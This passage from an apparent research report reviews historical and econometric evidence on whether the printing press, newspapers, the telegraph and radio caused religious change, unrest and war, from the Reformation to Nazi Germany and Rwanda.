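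Rubin's draft of January 2011 covers cities in the Empire with at least 5,000 people. Before any adjustment, 55.2 percent of the cities with a press became Protestant, compared with 54.7 percent of those without. After adjusting for size, universities, bishops and other features, Rubin found that cities with a press were 8.8 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1560. When Rubin used distance from Mainz as an instrument for having a press, the gap was 19.5 points.

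The estimate changed a good deal as Rubin revised the paper:

| Version | Who counts as having print | By 1530 | By 1560 | By 1600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin, January 2011 | Cities with a press by 1500 | 33 points | 19.5 points | 17 points, leaving out the Low Countries |
| Rubin, June 2011 | Cities within ten miles of a press | | | 57 points |
| Rubin, 2012 | Cities with a press by 1500 | 52 points | 44 points | 29 points |
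| Rubin, 2014 | Cities with a press by 1500 | | | At least 29 points |
| Boerner and colleagues | Towns with a press by 1500 | 33 points | | 36 points |

The 57-point figure comes from a version that Rubin (2011) circulated five months after the first. The 2012 version of *Printing and Protestants* added smaller cities and more controls, including distance from Zürich, where the reformer Huldrych Zwingli preached. In Rubin's published article of 2014, the 29 points by 1600 is a minimum. This is larger than the 19 points that people sometimes quote from the first draft, but it refers to a date forty years later.

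Rubin's first draft and his 2012 version both show the effect of presses fading over the century. Rubin thinks that presses mattered most while the new ideas were first spreading, and that politics later determined where those ideas lasted. When he extended the first draft to 373 cities across Europe, the effect shrank by 1560 and turned negative by 1600. The negative result disappeared once he left out Britain and the Low Countries, where rulers imposed or banned Protestantism.

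The estimated size of the effect depends heavily on the instrumental variable. In the 2012 version, before Rubin adjusted for anything, cities with a press were less likely to be Protestant. After he adjusted for other differences, they were 9 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1560, and with the instrument, 44 points more likely. Rubin's explanation is that bishops' towns attracted presses, because the Church bought so much printing, and also tended to stay Catholic. If so, a simple comparison would hide much of the effect. This is plausible, and his figures show both tendencies. But a different statistical method with the same instrument gave weaker results, and its estimate for 1600 was slightly negative and indistinguishable from zero.

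The method also fails if being near Mainz encouraged Protestantism for some reason other than presses. Rubin found that distance from Mainz did not predict whether a town was a free city or had a bishop, and that distance from other important cities did not predict which towns got a press. These checks make the instrument more credible, though they can't cover everything that differed between the Rhineland and the rest of Europe.

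Presses could also do more than persuade. Rubin notes that printing may have strengthened the urban middle class, which had its own quarrel with the Church and the old landowners. Jara-Figueroa, Yu and Hidalgo (2017), in *How the medium shapes the message*, used the same instrument and found that towns with early presses produced more famous scientists and artists, but found no clear effect on the number of political leaders. Towns with presses had therefore changed in several ways by 1550, and any of these changes could have affected their religion.

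### Printers' deaths and town clocks

Jeremiah Dittmar and Skipper Seabold collected records of nearly 300,000 editions printed from 1454 to 1600. For cities in German-speaking Europe, they classified authors as Protestant or Catholic from the wording of the titles of their works, which were long and descriptive. For authors whose religion is known, the method was correct 86 percent of the time.

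They looked at whether a city passed a Reformation law, which typically changed church services, set up public schools and expanded poor relief. In their 2017 draft, which covers 191 German-speaking cities, cities with one standard deviation more Protestant printing between 1518 and 1521 were 6 to 9 percentage points more likely to pass such a law by 1554. The link also held when comparing neighbouring cities, which shared many of the same regional influences.

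Towns might have printed Protestant works only because local readers already wanted them, so Dittmar and Seabold used printers' deaths to estimate the effect of competition. Many towns had only a few printing firms, which often agreed not to compete. These agreements tended to collapse when a master printer died, and new firms then moved in. A town that happened to lose a printer between 1508 and 1517 was therefore likely to have more competition when Luther's ideas arrived. Each death was associated with about one extra firm, and each extra firm raised the chance that the city would print at least 50 Protestant titles by 18 percentage points.

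Additional printing firms also led cities to print more Catholic works. In the same analysis, an extra firm raised the chance of a city printing at least 25 Catholic titles by 24 percentage points, and at least 25 Protestant titles by 14. Protestant printing increased more than Catholic printing only in total output and at the highest threshold. Competition seems to have increased religious argument on both sides, and the side challenging a monopoly had more to gain from that.

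The published version, *New media and competition* (Dittmar and Seabold, 2019), keeps the main conclusions. In a summary for the London School of Economics, Dittmar and Seabold add that one more printing firm lowered book prices in a city by 25 percent. An earlier version, *Media, Markets and Institutional Change* (Dittmar and Seabold, 2015), found that competition mattered most in cities with the least legal independence from feudal lords. That fits the idea that a second printer was most useful where the authorities could easily pressure the first.

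Their work comes closer than Rubin's to showing persuasion because it compares different content in the same medium. Protestant pamphlets were associated with religious laws, and manuals for merchants with city growth, while other kinds of printing were not reliably associated with growth. If presses had changed towns only by making them richer or better connected, the subject of the books should have mattered less.

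Boerner and colleagues found that towns with a public mechanical clock by 1450 were 34 to 40 percentage points more likely to have a press by 1500, probably because clockmakers had the metalworking skills that printers needed. Towns with a press were then 33 points more likely to be Protestant by 1530 and 36 points more likely by 1600. Clocks had no reliable effect on religion except through the press. The study reuses Rubin's data on presses and religion and his measure of distance from Mainz, so it can share his errors and isn't an independent third confirmation. It does add evidence against the idea that having any advanced technology was a sign that a town would rebel against Rome.

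### From Protestant towns to war

Rubin measures whether a town became Protestant, as do Boerner and colleagues, while Dittmar and Seabold measure whether it passed a law. None of this research counts battles, deaths or revolts, and both changes could happen peacefully. In many cities the council appointed a reforming preacher and confiscated the monasteries' property.

Boerner and colleagues write that the Reformation set off more than a century of religious wars, but they mention this as background and do not test it. Presses could even have raised the share of Protestant towns while making religious war less likely, because such a war needs two sides. Scandinavia became almost entirely Protestant and Spain stayed almost entirely Catholic, and neither had anything like the French wars of religion. If presses had converted every town in the Empire, there might have been less cause for war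 in 1618.

The Peasants' War, in which up to 100,000 people may have died, is the best candidate for a direct link between print and violence. Within a few months in 1525, printers produced about 25 editions of the Twelve Articles, the peasants' list of demands. One demand, the right to choose their own pastors, owed something to Luther. The printed list also helped coordinate the revolt by letting villages that had never met ask for the same things. But German peasants had been rebelling over rents, forests and serfdom for generations, and Luther soon called on the princes, also in print, to crush the revolt.

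A proper test would compare rural districts with similar soil, lordship and earlier unrest, some near a press and some far from one, to see which joined the revolt and when. Distance from Mainz would be a poor instrument for nearness to a press, because the revolt was strongest in the south-west, which is fairly close to Mainz and had a long history of peasant unrest. Without such a test, the claim that print caused the war is reasonable but unproven.

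### Objections and replies

Febvre and Martin, whose book celebrates printing, called the idea that it gave birth to the Reformation "ridiculous". Rubin questions this, but he claims only that the press was one of several causes. Other research supports the view that there were several. In *Adopting a New Religion*, the economist Davide Cantoni argues that it was safer for a lord to convert if a strong neighbour had already done so. In Dittmar and Meisenzahl's *The Protestant Reformation, Economic Institutions, and Development*, an additional outbreak of plague in the early 1500s raised a city's chance of adopting a Reformation law by 10 to 25 percent. Protestants and Catholics taught different things about plague, so an epidemic gave people a reason to choose between them.

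The historian Robert Scribner doubted that print drove the Reformation because most people learned about it by listening. Rubin replies that the preachers and the people reading aloud got their material from pamphlets. Both can be right. If preachers carried printed arguments to towns without a press, then comparing towns with and without presses understates print's total effect. But because most people heard the arguments secondhand, print also worked through people whom listeners already trusted, and pamphlets alone might have convinced far fewer.

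The Hussite revolt is harder to attribute to print because it began before Europe had printing presses. Jan Hus, a preacher in Prague, made many of the same complaints about the clergy a century before Luther, and the Church burned him in 1415. Rubin argues that the revolt still shows the importance of print, because without presses the Hussite movement never spread beyond Bohemia and the Church suppressed the other early dissenters fairly easily. Another possible explanation is that the Hussites preached in Czech and had a national cause that put off German speakers.

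The Hussites fought a long religious war in one country without a printing press, which is evidence against the claim that print made such wars more likely. From 1419 to the 1430s, they defeated several crusades and won concessions from the Church, relying on preachers and handwritten texts. Print probably helped a similar quarrel cross borders later, which is a different effect.

A last objection is that Luther's movement grew while the Ottoman army was threatening central Europe, in the 1520s and 1530s. The Ottomans besieged Vienna in 1529. The emperor, Charles V, needed the Protestant princes' help, so he made concessions and put off attacking them. The economist Murat Iyigun has argued that this pressure helps to explain why Luther's movement survived when earlier ones did not. Rubin accepts the point but replies that it can't explain which towns converted, because the Ottomans threatened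 the whole Empire at once. His reply defends his comparison between towns, but not the broader claim that Luther succeeded where Hus had failed because of print, since the Ottoman threat is another difference between 1415 and 1517.

### Printing in Asia and the Ottoman Empire

Europe was late to printing. According to Quillette, the Chinese were printing books by the ninth century at the latest, usually by carving a whole page into a block of wood. Printers in China and Korea later made movable type from wood, ceramic and metal. The oldest dated printed book, a Chinese Buddhist text, is from 868, and the oldest surviving book printed with metal type is Korean, from 1377.

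Several of the conditions that helped Luther existed much earlier in East Asia, but neither China nor Korea had a close equivalent of the Reformation. Carving woodblocks took little capital, and a commercial printer could store the blocks and print more copies whenever buyers appeared. China had many competing printers by the twelfth century. But for long periods a single government ruled China and examined candidates for state careers on an official list of classics, which gave printers a large, safe market for orthodox books. In Korea the court controlled most metal type and printed mainly in classical Chinese, which few people could read.

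This contrast supports the view that the effect of print depended on divided political authority, but it is not evidence that printing kept East Asia calm. China had enormous rebellions both before and after it had printed books, and historians seldom blame them on printing.

The Ottoman case is almost the reverse. Jewish printers had worked in Istanbul since the 1490s, but the first press with permission to print books in Turkish opened in 1727, run by İbrahim Müteferrika, a Hungarian former captive. His permit excluded religious books. His first title, an Arabic–Turkish dictionary, came out in 1729. In September 1730 a former soldier, Patrona Halil, led a revolt that killed the grand vizier and forced Sultan Ahmed III from the throne.

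Ibrahim Müteferrika's press opened in Istanbul in 1727, and a revolt overthrew Sultan Ahmed III three years later. By then Müteferrika had printed fewer than ten titles, mostly histories and reference works, in runs of around 500 to 1,000 copies. The rebels were angry about taxes, defeats by Persia and the luxury of the court. The books are not a plausible cause of the revolt, and Müteferrika went on printing under the next sultan. Someone who knew only the dates could still mistake the revolt for an effect of the press.

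### Coding the three cases

The table applies the fixed start dates and the windows of 10, 25 and 50 years to each country. It gives the earliest and latest plausible years where a start date is uncertain. It leaves out small feuds, such as the war over Mainz in 1461.

| Place and start date | First onset afterwards | Lag | Windows that include it |
|---|---|---|---|
| German lands, arrival, 1450 | Peasants' War, 1524 | 74 years | None |
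| German lands, mass adoption, 1480 or 1500 | Peasants' War, 1524 | 44 or 24 years | 50 years; also 25 if the later date is right |
| France, arrival, 1470 | Nobles' revolt against the regent, 1485 | 15 years | 25 and 50 years |
| Castile, arrival, 1472 | War over the succession, 1475 | 3 years | All |
| England, arrival, 1476 | Fight for the crown, 1483 | 7 years | All |
| China, arrival, about 700 or 868 | An Lushan's rebellion, 755, or peasant risings, 874 | 55 or 6 years | None or all |
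| Korea, arrival, 1234 or 1377 | Soldiers' revolt, 1270, or fall of the dynasty, 1392 | 36 or 15 years | 50 years; also 25 if the later date is right |
| Ottoman Empire, arrival, 1727 | Patrona Halil's revolt, 1730 | 3 years | All |
| Ottoman Empire, mass adoption, about 1870 | Balkan uprisings, 1875 | 5 years | All |

Political instability began within 25 years of the press's arrival in France, Castile and England, three of the four western European countries in the table. In all three, however, noble families were fighting over who should rule, as they had before the press came. The evidence that print changed people's beliefs is strongest for the German lands, but nothing on the scale of the Peasants' War happened there for 74 years after the press arrived. Counted from mass adoption instead, that war falls within the 50-year window, and it is the only entry in the table for which persuasion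 through print is a serious explanation. The French wars of religion and the Thirty Years' War fall outside every window.

The mass-adoption date is missing for Korea and China. Commercial printing spread through Chinese towns over several centuries, and historians don't agree on a year. Korea had little commercial printing before the 1800s. The arrival date for China is also uncertain, and depending on the date used, China had either no onset of instability within fifty years of printing's arrival or one within six.

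The Ottoman revolt of 1730 is a borderline onset. The dynasty and its institutions survived, so the revolt resembles a coup that replaces one ruler with another, which the Task Force would exclude. But by some accounts the new sultan's government killed thousands of Halil's supporters, which would exceed the threshold of 1,000 deaths. A generous count would include the revolt, with a note beside the date that print did not contribute.

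## Pamphlets, newspapers and the telegraph

In England, the number of surviving printed titles more than doubled in 1641 and nearly doubled again in 1642, the year the king and Parliament went to war. The king's government had begun to fail before most of the pamphlets appeared, and its failure is a large part of the reason printers could publish them. The English case is therefore weaker evidence that a freer medium destabilises a country than the dates alone suggest, although those dates seem to fit the claim better than any others in the record.

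*Reverse causation*, in which the supposed effect produced the supposed cause, is a particular risk in studying the history of media, because governments try to control the press and a government that is losing control of a country usually loses control of its printers too.

An invented example shows how misleading this can be. Out of 1,000 country-years, the government is crumbling in 20. Civil war follows half of the crumbling years and 1 percent of the rest. Printing surges in 16 of the 20 crumbling years and in 4 of the other 980, and it has no effect on anything. War follows about 8 of the 20 surges, or 40 percent, but only about 12 of the 980 years without a surge, or 1.2 percent. The risk ratio is above 30 even though printing had no effect.

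### England in the 1640s

Before 1641 the English crown relied on the Stationers' Company, the London guild of printers and booksellers, to police the presses. Royal courts, above all Star Chamber, punished offenders. In *De facto freedom, de facto authority*, Mendle (1995) describes this arrangement as a century-long partnership that collapsed in 1641.

The table shows yearly counts of surviving titles alongside political events. The counts come from Clegg's *The end of censorship* (2009) and Far Outliers' *Roles of English Print Media in 1640s* (2023), an extract from a book by the historian Jonathan Healey.

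| Year | Surviving titles | Political events |
|---|---|---|
| 1630s | Just over 600 a year | Charles I rules without Parliament. Scotland rebels over a new prayer book and fights him in 1639 |
| 1640 | 848 | A Scottish army occupies the north of England. The king, out of money, has to summon Parliament |
| 1641 | 2,042 or 2,177 | Parliament has the king's chief minister executed in May and abolishes Star Chamber in July. Catholics rise in Ireland in October |
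| 1642 | 4,188 | The king tries to arrest five members of the Commons in January and raises his standard for war in August |

By the end of 1640 the king had lost a war and most of his freedom of action, but printing had risen only about 40 percent above its 1630s average. Most of the increase came later. The increase is measured in titles, which overstates the growth in reading matter because an eight-page pamphlet counts as much as a Bible. The two totals for 1641 may differ because librarians keep correcting the catalogues used for such counts, a problem that Lahti, Ilomäki and Tolonen (2015) discuss in *A Quantitative Study of History in the English Short-Title Catalogue*.

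Some accounts of the period show a much steeper rise, but much of it reflects when one London bookseller, George Thomason, started his collection. The historian Christopher Hill, in *The printing explosion 1640-1660* (republished in 2026), contrasts Thomason's 22 purchases in 1640 with more than 2,000 in 1642. Thomason aimed to acquire a copy of everything published, but he began collecting systematically only when Parliament met in November 1640, as Fortescue (1908) explains in the preface to the *Catalogue of the Pamphlets, Books, Newspapers, and Manuscripts* of his collection.

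According to Clegg, most historians attribute the growth of printing to the end of censorship, but the bibliographers D. F. McKenzie and Sheila Lambert have challenged the importance of the lapse in licensing. If they are right, the obvious alternative is that printing grew because people wanted to read about the crisis. In both explanations, the crisis began before printing grew.

The pattern repeated. Parliament restored licensing in 1643, with only partial success, and Oliver Cromwell's government later enforced the law more strictly. Thomason called the pamphlets of those years "few and inconsiderable". Cromwell died in 1658 and the regime collapsed. Fortescue notes that 1659 and 1660 are among the years with the most items in Thomason's collection.

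Print may still have helped turn a political crisis into a war. *Secret Printing and the Crisis of 1640* describes a secret press in England that distributed pro-Scottish tracts in 1640 defending resistance to the king, so some radical print came before the collapse. In Healey's account, lurid reports of naked sects and female preachers added to a feeling that the old order was dissolving. Pamphlets about the Irish rising of 1641 greatly inflated the number of Protestants killed, which made it harder for either side to trust the other with an army. The audience was large for the time. Perhaps 30 percent of men and 10 percent of women could read, with rates more than twice as high in London, according to a passage from Anna Keay's *The Restless Republic* quoted in *The rise of the newspapers was itself an aspect of the explosion* (2026).

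So most likely, defeat and bankruptcy freed the press, and the press then made compromise harder. A single case in one country is not enough to estimate how much harder.

### France in 1789, and presses freed in calmer times

Events in France followed a similar sequence. In July 1788 Louis XVI's nearly bankrupt government asked educated people for their views on how to assemble the Estates-General, a national body that had not met since 1614. Writers treated this as permission to publish. The historian Antoine de Baecque counted roughly 200 political pamphlets from 1787, 800 from 1788 and 3,300 from 1789. Well over a hundred new periodicals started in Paris in 1789, many of them after the fall of the Bastille in July.

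Pamphlets shaped the French Revolution. Emmanuel Sieyès's *What Is the Third Estate?* was especially influential and argued that commoners were the nation. But the pamphleteers were writing about the Estates-General, which the king would not have called if he had been solvent. In January 1800, after Napoleon had secured power, he closed most of the political newspapers in Paris.

A better test is a country that freed its press while its government was reasonably secure. England did so in 1695, when Parliament let the licensing law lapse, partly because members disliked the Stationers' monopoly. London had a daily newspaper by 1702. The next serious rising, in 1715, took place mostly in Scotland and was about which family should hold the throne. Sweden abolished most political censorship in 1766, and six years later its king seized power in a coup with the help of army officers. Two cases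 are weak evidence, but a public roused by print did not bring down the government in either one.

### The penny press and what came after it

Until the 1830s a daily newspaper was a luxury. New York's commercial papers cost six cents. In 1833 Benjamin Day launched the *Sun* at one cent, made up the difference with advertising, and within two years claimed to sell nearly 20,000 copies a day. In 1836 Émile de Girardin's *La Presse* charged 40 francs a year, half the usual price of a Paris subscription. Britain taxed newspapers until 1855. The *Daily Telegraph* appeared that year and soon cut its price to a penny. By the early 1860s it was selling about 140,000 copies a day, roughly twice as many as *The Times*.

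The American census recorded daily newspaper circulation of about 758,000 in 1850, 2.6 million in 1870 and 15 million in 1900. That is about one copy for every five free households in 1850 and nearly one for every household in 1900. The United States crossed the threshold for mass adoption, one copy for every four households, in about 1855.

Six years later the United States was in a civil war. Newspapers in the North and South inflamed the quarrel over slavery, and an editor in either region could make money by reprinting the other side's worst insults. But secession began in the slave states, which in 1850 had only about half as many newspaper copies per free resident as the free states. If newspapers had been the main cause, the free states should have been more rebellious.

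In France, the revolution of 1848 came twelve years after *La Presse* was founded. But newspapers reached a mass readership only around 1880, and the French republic then survived for sixty years, until the German invasion of 1940. Germany's cheap local dailies multiplied in the 1880s, and its monarchy fell in 1918 after four years of war. Great Britain had no onset of instability, but the United Kingdom had one in Ireland, where a war of independence began in 1919.

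### Newspapers and the revolutions of 1848

The revolutions of 1848 are a good test because they affected dozens of states at once. Revolt began in Palermo in January, brought down the French king in February, and reached Vienna, Berlin and Milan in March. Newspapers and travellers carried word from city to city, and the news from Paris encouraged revolt elsewhere.

But press freedom does not predict where the revolutions broke out. Britain had one of the freest presses in Europe and a mass workers' movement, Chartism, with its own newspaper, the *Northern Star*. The Chartists held a huge meeting in London in April 1848 and then dispersed. Belgium also had a free press and stayed calm. In the German states and the Austrian Empire, governments censored newspapers until the revolutions began, and hundreds of political papers then appeared. Food prices, which rose after the bad harvests and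 potato blight of 1845–47, fit the timing better, but Britain and Belgium suffered from the same shortages. The difference seems to be that their middle classes could already vote.

### Did newspapers cause the war of 1898?

The best-known claim about the power of newspapers is that William Randolph Hearst and Joseph Pulitzer drove the United States into war with Spain. They were competing for readers in New York, and both filled their front pages with reports of Spanish atrocities in Cuba, where a revolt had begun in 1895. When the battleship *Maine* blew up in Havana harbour in February 1898, killing more than 260 men, Hearst's *Journal* blamed Spain within days and sold over a million copies. Congress declared war in April.

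The media historian W. Joseph Campbell has argued that Hearst probably never cabled an illustrator in Cuba, "You furnish the pictures, and I'll furnish the war." The only source for the famous story is a 1901 memoir by a reporter who was in neither New York nor Havana at the time. The message would also have made little sense, because Cuba was already at war.

Campbell and other historians also point out that most American newspapers were calmer than those in New York, and that President McKinley's papers contain little evidence that the New York press influenced him. There were other strong pressures for war. Spain's policy of forcing rural Cubans into camps had killed more than 100,000 people, and Spain refused to grant independence. In March, a sober speech about the camps by Senator Redfield Proctor moved conservatives who despised Hearst. Hearst and Pulitzer may have made it riskier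 for politicians to wait, but a war between countries would not count as an instability onset in the United States.

### What newspapers did to voters

The best quantitative evidence concerns ordinary elections. *The Effect of Newspaper Entry and Exit on Electoral Politics* (Gentzkow, Shapiro and Sinkinson, 2011) uses records of when daily newspapers opened and closed across the United States from 1869 to 2004, focusing on the years up to 1928. It tests whether turnout and vote shares in the affected places changed when a newspaper opened or closed. Towns that attract a newspaper may already be growing or becoming more political, so the study relies on the exact timing of these events and allows for existing trends.

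Gentzkow and colleagues found that one extra newspaper raised turnout by about 0.3 percentage points in presidential and congressional elections. Most of that came from a town's first paper. They found no evidence that Republican or Democratic papers won votes for their own parties, and their estimates were precise enough to rule out even moderate effects. These papers were openly partisan, and many readers had no other regular source of national news. Few conditions seem better suited to mass persuasion, but newspapers mostly got people to vote for the party they would have chosen anyway.

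A newspaper that confirms its readers' loyalties could still make them angrier, and vote shares would not show that. The comparison also misses any effect the press as a whole had on the entire country at once.

Reverse causation, from politics to the press, seems to have been weak in this period. In *Do Newspapers Serve the State?*, Gentzkow, Petek and colleagues asked whether winning control of a state government helped a party's newspapers between 1869 and 1928. They compared states before and after power changed hands, and states one party narrowly won with states it narrowly lost. Neither comparison showed any effect on the balance between Republican and Democratic papers. They found one exception, the South during Reconstruction, when political order was at its weakest.

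Newspapers can also help those in office. *Meet the Press* (Drago, Nannicini and Sobbrio, 2014) studied Italian cities between 1993 and 2010 and found that the arrival of a newspaper raised turnout, made city government more efficient and improved the sitting mayor's chance of re-election.

### How unrest spread before the telegraph and with it

In 1830–31 English farm labourers burned haystacks and smashed threshing machines in about 3,000 incidents known as the Swing riots. *The Social Dynamics of Collective Action* (Leon-Ablan, Aidt and Satchell, 2021) examined which links between parishes best explained the spread. It found that news travelled mostly between neighbours and through trading centres, and that mass media and transport networks mattered less. A summary for the Journal of Politics adds that local organisers also helped, judging by the number of political petitions each place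 had sent to Parliament.

Aidt and Leon-Ablan (2021) found in *The Interaction of Structural Factors and Diffusion in Social Unrest* that this contagion, in which a riot in one parish set off riots in others, more than tripled the direct effect of local economic grievances. Unrest could evidently spread fast without mass media. But newspapers were still heavily taxed in 1830, so the riots are weak evidence of what a penny press would have done.

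In the 1840s the telegraph cut the usual delay of news from Washington to families in the American Midwest by seven days. *Women, Rails and Telegraphs* (García-Jimeno, Iglesias and Yildirim, 2018) is the closest study of its effect on protest. It examines the Temperance Crusade of 1873–74, in which American women marched on saloons and pressed the owners to close. Towns on the same line might have protested alike because they shared a religion or a drinking problem, so the paper uses railway accidents, which interrupted the links between towns for reasons unrelated to alcohol.

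"Information Networks and Collective Action: Evidence from the Women's Temperance Crusade" found that news of protests in nearby towns, carried by rail and telegraph, was one of the main things that spread the movement, and that the two networks reinforced each other. It also found signs that women were learning from what had worked elsewhere. That is closer to coordination than to persuasion, since a telegram reporting that a saloon had closed gave women who already opposed drink a reason to think a march would succeed.

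The telegraph could help governments at least as much. On 11 May 1857 operators in Delhi telegraphed that mutinous Indian soldiers had reached the city. Two days later British officers in Lahore disarmed their own Indian regiments before they could act on the news. The rebels understood the threat and cut hundreds of miles of wire. In France the state kept the telegraph for its own use until 1851, and Louis-Napoleon's ministers used it to direct local officials during his coup that December. The evidence that the telegraph helped governments suppress unrest consists mainly of stories like these, so it can't be weighed against the temperance estimate.

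### Coding the English press, newspapers and the telegraph

| Place and start date | First onset afterwards | Lag | Windows that include it |
|---|---|---|---|
| English press, 1641 | Civil war, 1642, or fall of Cromwell's regime, 1659 | 1 or 18 years | All, or 25 and 50 years |
| Newspapers, United States, arrival, 1833 | Civil War, 1861 | 28 years | 50 years |
| Newspapers, United States, mass adoption, about 1855 | Civil War, 1861 | 6 years | All |
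| Newspapers, France, arrival, 1836 | Revolution, 1848 | 12 years | 25 and 50 years |
| Newspapers, France, mass adoption, about 1880 | Fall of the republic, 1940 | 60 years | None |
| Newspapers, United Kingdom, arrival, 1855 | Irish war of independence, 1919 | 64 years | None |
| Newspapers, United Kingdom, mass adoption, 1890 or 1900 | Irish war of independence, 1919 | 29 or 19 years | 50 years; also 25 if the later date is right |
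| Newspapers, Germany, arrival, 1883 | Revolution, 1918 | 35 years | 50 years |
| Newspapers, Germany, mass adoption, 1890 or 1900 | Revolution, 1918 | 28 or 18 years | 50 years; also 25 if the later date is right |
| Telegraph, United States, arrival, 1844 | Civil War, 1861 | 17 years | 25 and 50 years |
| Telegraph, France, arrival, 1851 | Paris Commune, 1871 | 20 years | 25 and 50 years |
| Telegraph, United Kingdom, arrival, about 1840 | Irish war of independence, 1919 | 79 years | None |
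| Telegraph, Prussia, arrival, 1849 | Revolution, 1918 | 69 years | None |

Measuring from the telegraph's mass adoption in the 1850s changes the results little. The lag falls to around ten years in the United States and about sixteen in France, and the United Kingdom and Prussia still have no onset of instability within fifty years.

The English entry depends on when the instability began. On the better reading of the Task Force's rules, the episode started with the Scottish war of 1639, so England was already unstable in 1641 and the civil war is not a new onset. The first later candidate is then 1659. Counting the English war of 1642 as a separate episode would give England the shortest lag in the table.

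Under the same rules, Louis-Napoleon's coup in France counts as part of an earlier episode because it came within five years of the 1848 revolution, even though it happened in the year the public first gained access to the telegraph. If the count started in 1845, when the French state built its first electric line, it would instead record the 1848 revolution, with a lag of three years. The Indian rebellion is missing because the Task Force's list covers only independent countries. Including it would add a very short lag, though in that case the telegraph helped the government win.

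The adoption dates for newspapers outside the United States come from rough circulation estimates and could be wrong by a decade. The American Civil War, the Irish war and the German revolution each appear under both newspapers and the telegraph, so the table has fewer events than rows.

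## Radio and television

A government could silence a radio station more easily than the printers of the Reformation, who worked in hundreds of workshops across dozens of territories. Reaching one more listener cost almost nothing, but a transmitter was expensive, needed its own frequency and was hard to hide, so most governments owned or licensed the broadcasters from the start. Radio and television are therefore a good test of whether a medium's political effect depends on who controls it. The evidence from Germany is especially clear because control changed overnight while the transmitters stayed in place.

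### German radio before and after Hitler took office

German stations began regular broadcasts in 1923, and from 1926 to 1928 regulations kept politics off the air. In 1929 the Nazis and other right-wing parties organised a referendum against the country's reparations payments. The government campaigned against it on the radio, and from then on political programmes favoured the republic. Nazi politicians appeared on air only four times before Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933. In the five weeks before the election of 5 March they appeared 28 times, and Hitler alone spoke 16 times.

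Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015) used these changes as a natural experiment in *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*. They calculated radio signal strength in about 950 districts from the terrain and the transmitters' position and power, and confirmed that districts with a stronger signal had more subscribers. Then they compared how the Nazi vote changed in districts with strong and weak signals, controlling for region, population, distance from a large city and how people had voted in 1924.

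In 1928, when radio was still apolitical, reception made no difference to the Nazi vote. In September 1930 the Nazis won 18.2 percent, and Adena and colleagues estimate that they would have won 22.3 percent without radio. In March 1933, when the Nazis controlled the stations, they won 43.9 percent, compared with an estimated 41.0 percent without radio. The effect changed direction even when the researchers held each district's signal strength constant, so new transmitters can't explain the change.

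Adena and colleagues also estimated persuasion rates, the share of the audience whose behaviour a message changed. The rate was 36.8 percent for the 1930 message not to vote for extremists and 9.8 percent for the 1933 message to vote for the Nazis. Both figures assume that four voters listened to each subscribed set. The Nazi campaign was shorter and aimed mainly at poor workers, who seldom owned a radio, and it is easier to put people off a party than to win them over to it. For comparison, Adena and colleagues cite an estimate of 12 percent for the American channel Fox News.

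The 2.9 points that the Nazis gained in 1933 may overstate the effect of their own propaganda. The calculation measures a switch from anti-Nazi to pro-Nazi programmes, so part of the gain could come from the earlier programmes losing their effect.

Even so, the 2.9 points mattered, because the Nazis and their nationalist allies, who won 8 percent, had only a narrow majority. Without radio they would have had about 49 percent, unless the lost votes had gone to the allies. But Hitler was already chancellor, controlled the police and was arresting Communist leaders. President Hindenburg had appointed him after an election in which the Nazi vote fell to 33 percent. Radio helped Hitler consolidate his power, but the evidence suggests that it had made it harder for him to gain power in the three years before his appointment.

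Later broadcasts helped turn neighbours against one another. Adena and colleagues measured how many Jews had been deported from each city by 1942, when most deportations still began with a denunciation by a local person. In cities where the radio signal was one standard deviation stronger, deportations were 21 percent higher, and people sent 22 percent more antisemitic letters to the Nazi newspaper *Der Stürmer*.

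The effect depended on what listeners already believed. It was several times larger than average in cities whose inhabitants had massacred Jews during the Black Death. Economists use these massacres as a sign of long-standing antisemitism. In cities that had a medieval Jewish community but no massacre, a stronger signal reduced deportations by 28 percent and letters by 45 percent. If people had only learned from the radio that they could attack Jews without punishment, the broadcasts should not have reduced hostility anywhere. Adena and colleagues conclude that the broadcasts changed some listeners' minds, in one direction or the other. The medieval massacres are a very indirect measure of opinion in the 1930s, but cities that had voted for the far right in 1924 also responded more strongly.

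### Hate radio in Rwanda

Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM) opened in July 1993. Hutu extremists close to the Rwandan government had founded it, and its mix of music, gossip and news soon made it the most popular station in the country. After the president's plane was shot down in April 1994, extremists seized the government and began to exterminate the Tutsi minority, killing at least 500,000 people in about a hundred days. RTLM called Tutsis cockroaches, named people to kill and made it clear that nobody would punish the killers.

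Yanagizawa-Drott (2014), in *Propaganda and Conflict*, used the way Rwanda's hills block radio signals as a natural experiment to estimate how much of the killing the station caused. He calculated what share of each of 1,065 villages had reception, then compared villages in the same commune, a local district, adjusting for their altitude and distance from the transmitter. He measured participation by the number of people whom local courts later prosecuted. There were about 77,000 cases against militia members and organisers, and 432,000 against people who had acted outside any organised group.

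Villages with full coverage had 62 to 69 percent more participants than villages with none. One standard deviation more coverage increased the number of participants by 12 to 13 percent, which is a better guide because few villages had close to full coverage. Militia violence in a village also rose when neighbouring villages could hear the station, even if that village could not. This spillover reached about ten kilometres and was larger in total than the direct effect.

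Yanagizawa-Drott attributes about 51,000 participants, or 10 percent of the total, to RTLM. About 22,000 of them belonged to militias, nearly 30 percent of all militia participants. The other 29,000 were less than 7 percent of those who acted outside the militias. The station therefore seems to have had a much greater effect on militias than on ordinary civilians.

Villages with good reception might have differed in other ways, or survivors there might have found it easier to bring charges. Yanagizawa-Drott tested this with Radio Rwanda, the government's older and less extreme station, and found that its reception had no effect on prosecutions. In a household survey from 1999–2000, he also found that surviving mothers had lost more of their children in villages that received RTLM, but only among families who had lived there during the genocide.

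### The dispute over the Rwandan estimate

In *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*, Straus tested the popular account of the Rwandan genocide, in which killers carried a machete in one hand and a radio in the other. He surveyed 210 convicted perpetrators who had confessed, chosen at random in 15 prisons in 2002. When he asked whether the radio had led them to take part, 15 percent of those who answered said yes, and nobody named it as the main reason. Most said they joined after an official, a local notable or a group of violent men recruited them in person.

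Straus also found a mismatch in timing. Most of the killing happened between early April and early May, while most of the inflammatory broadcasts in the surviving transcripts date from mid-May or later. But only four of the 34 transcripts are known to come from the first month, so there is very little record of what RTLM broadcast during the worst killing.

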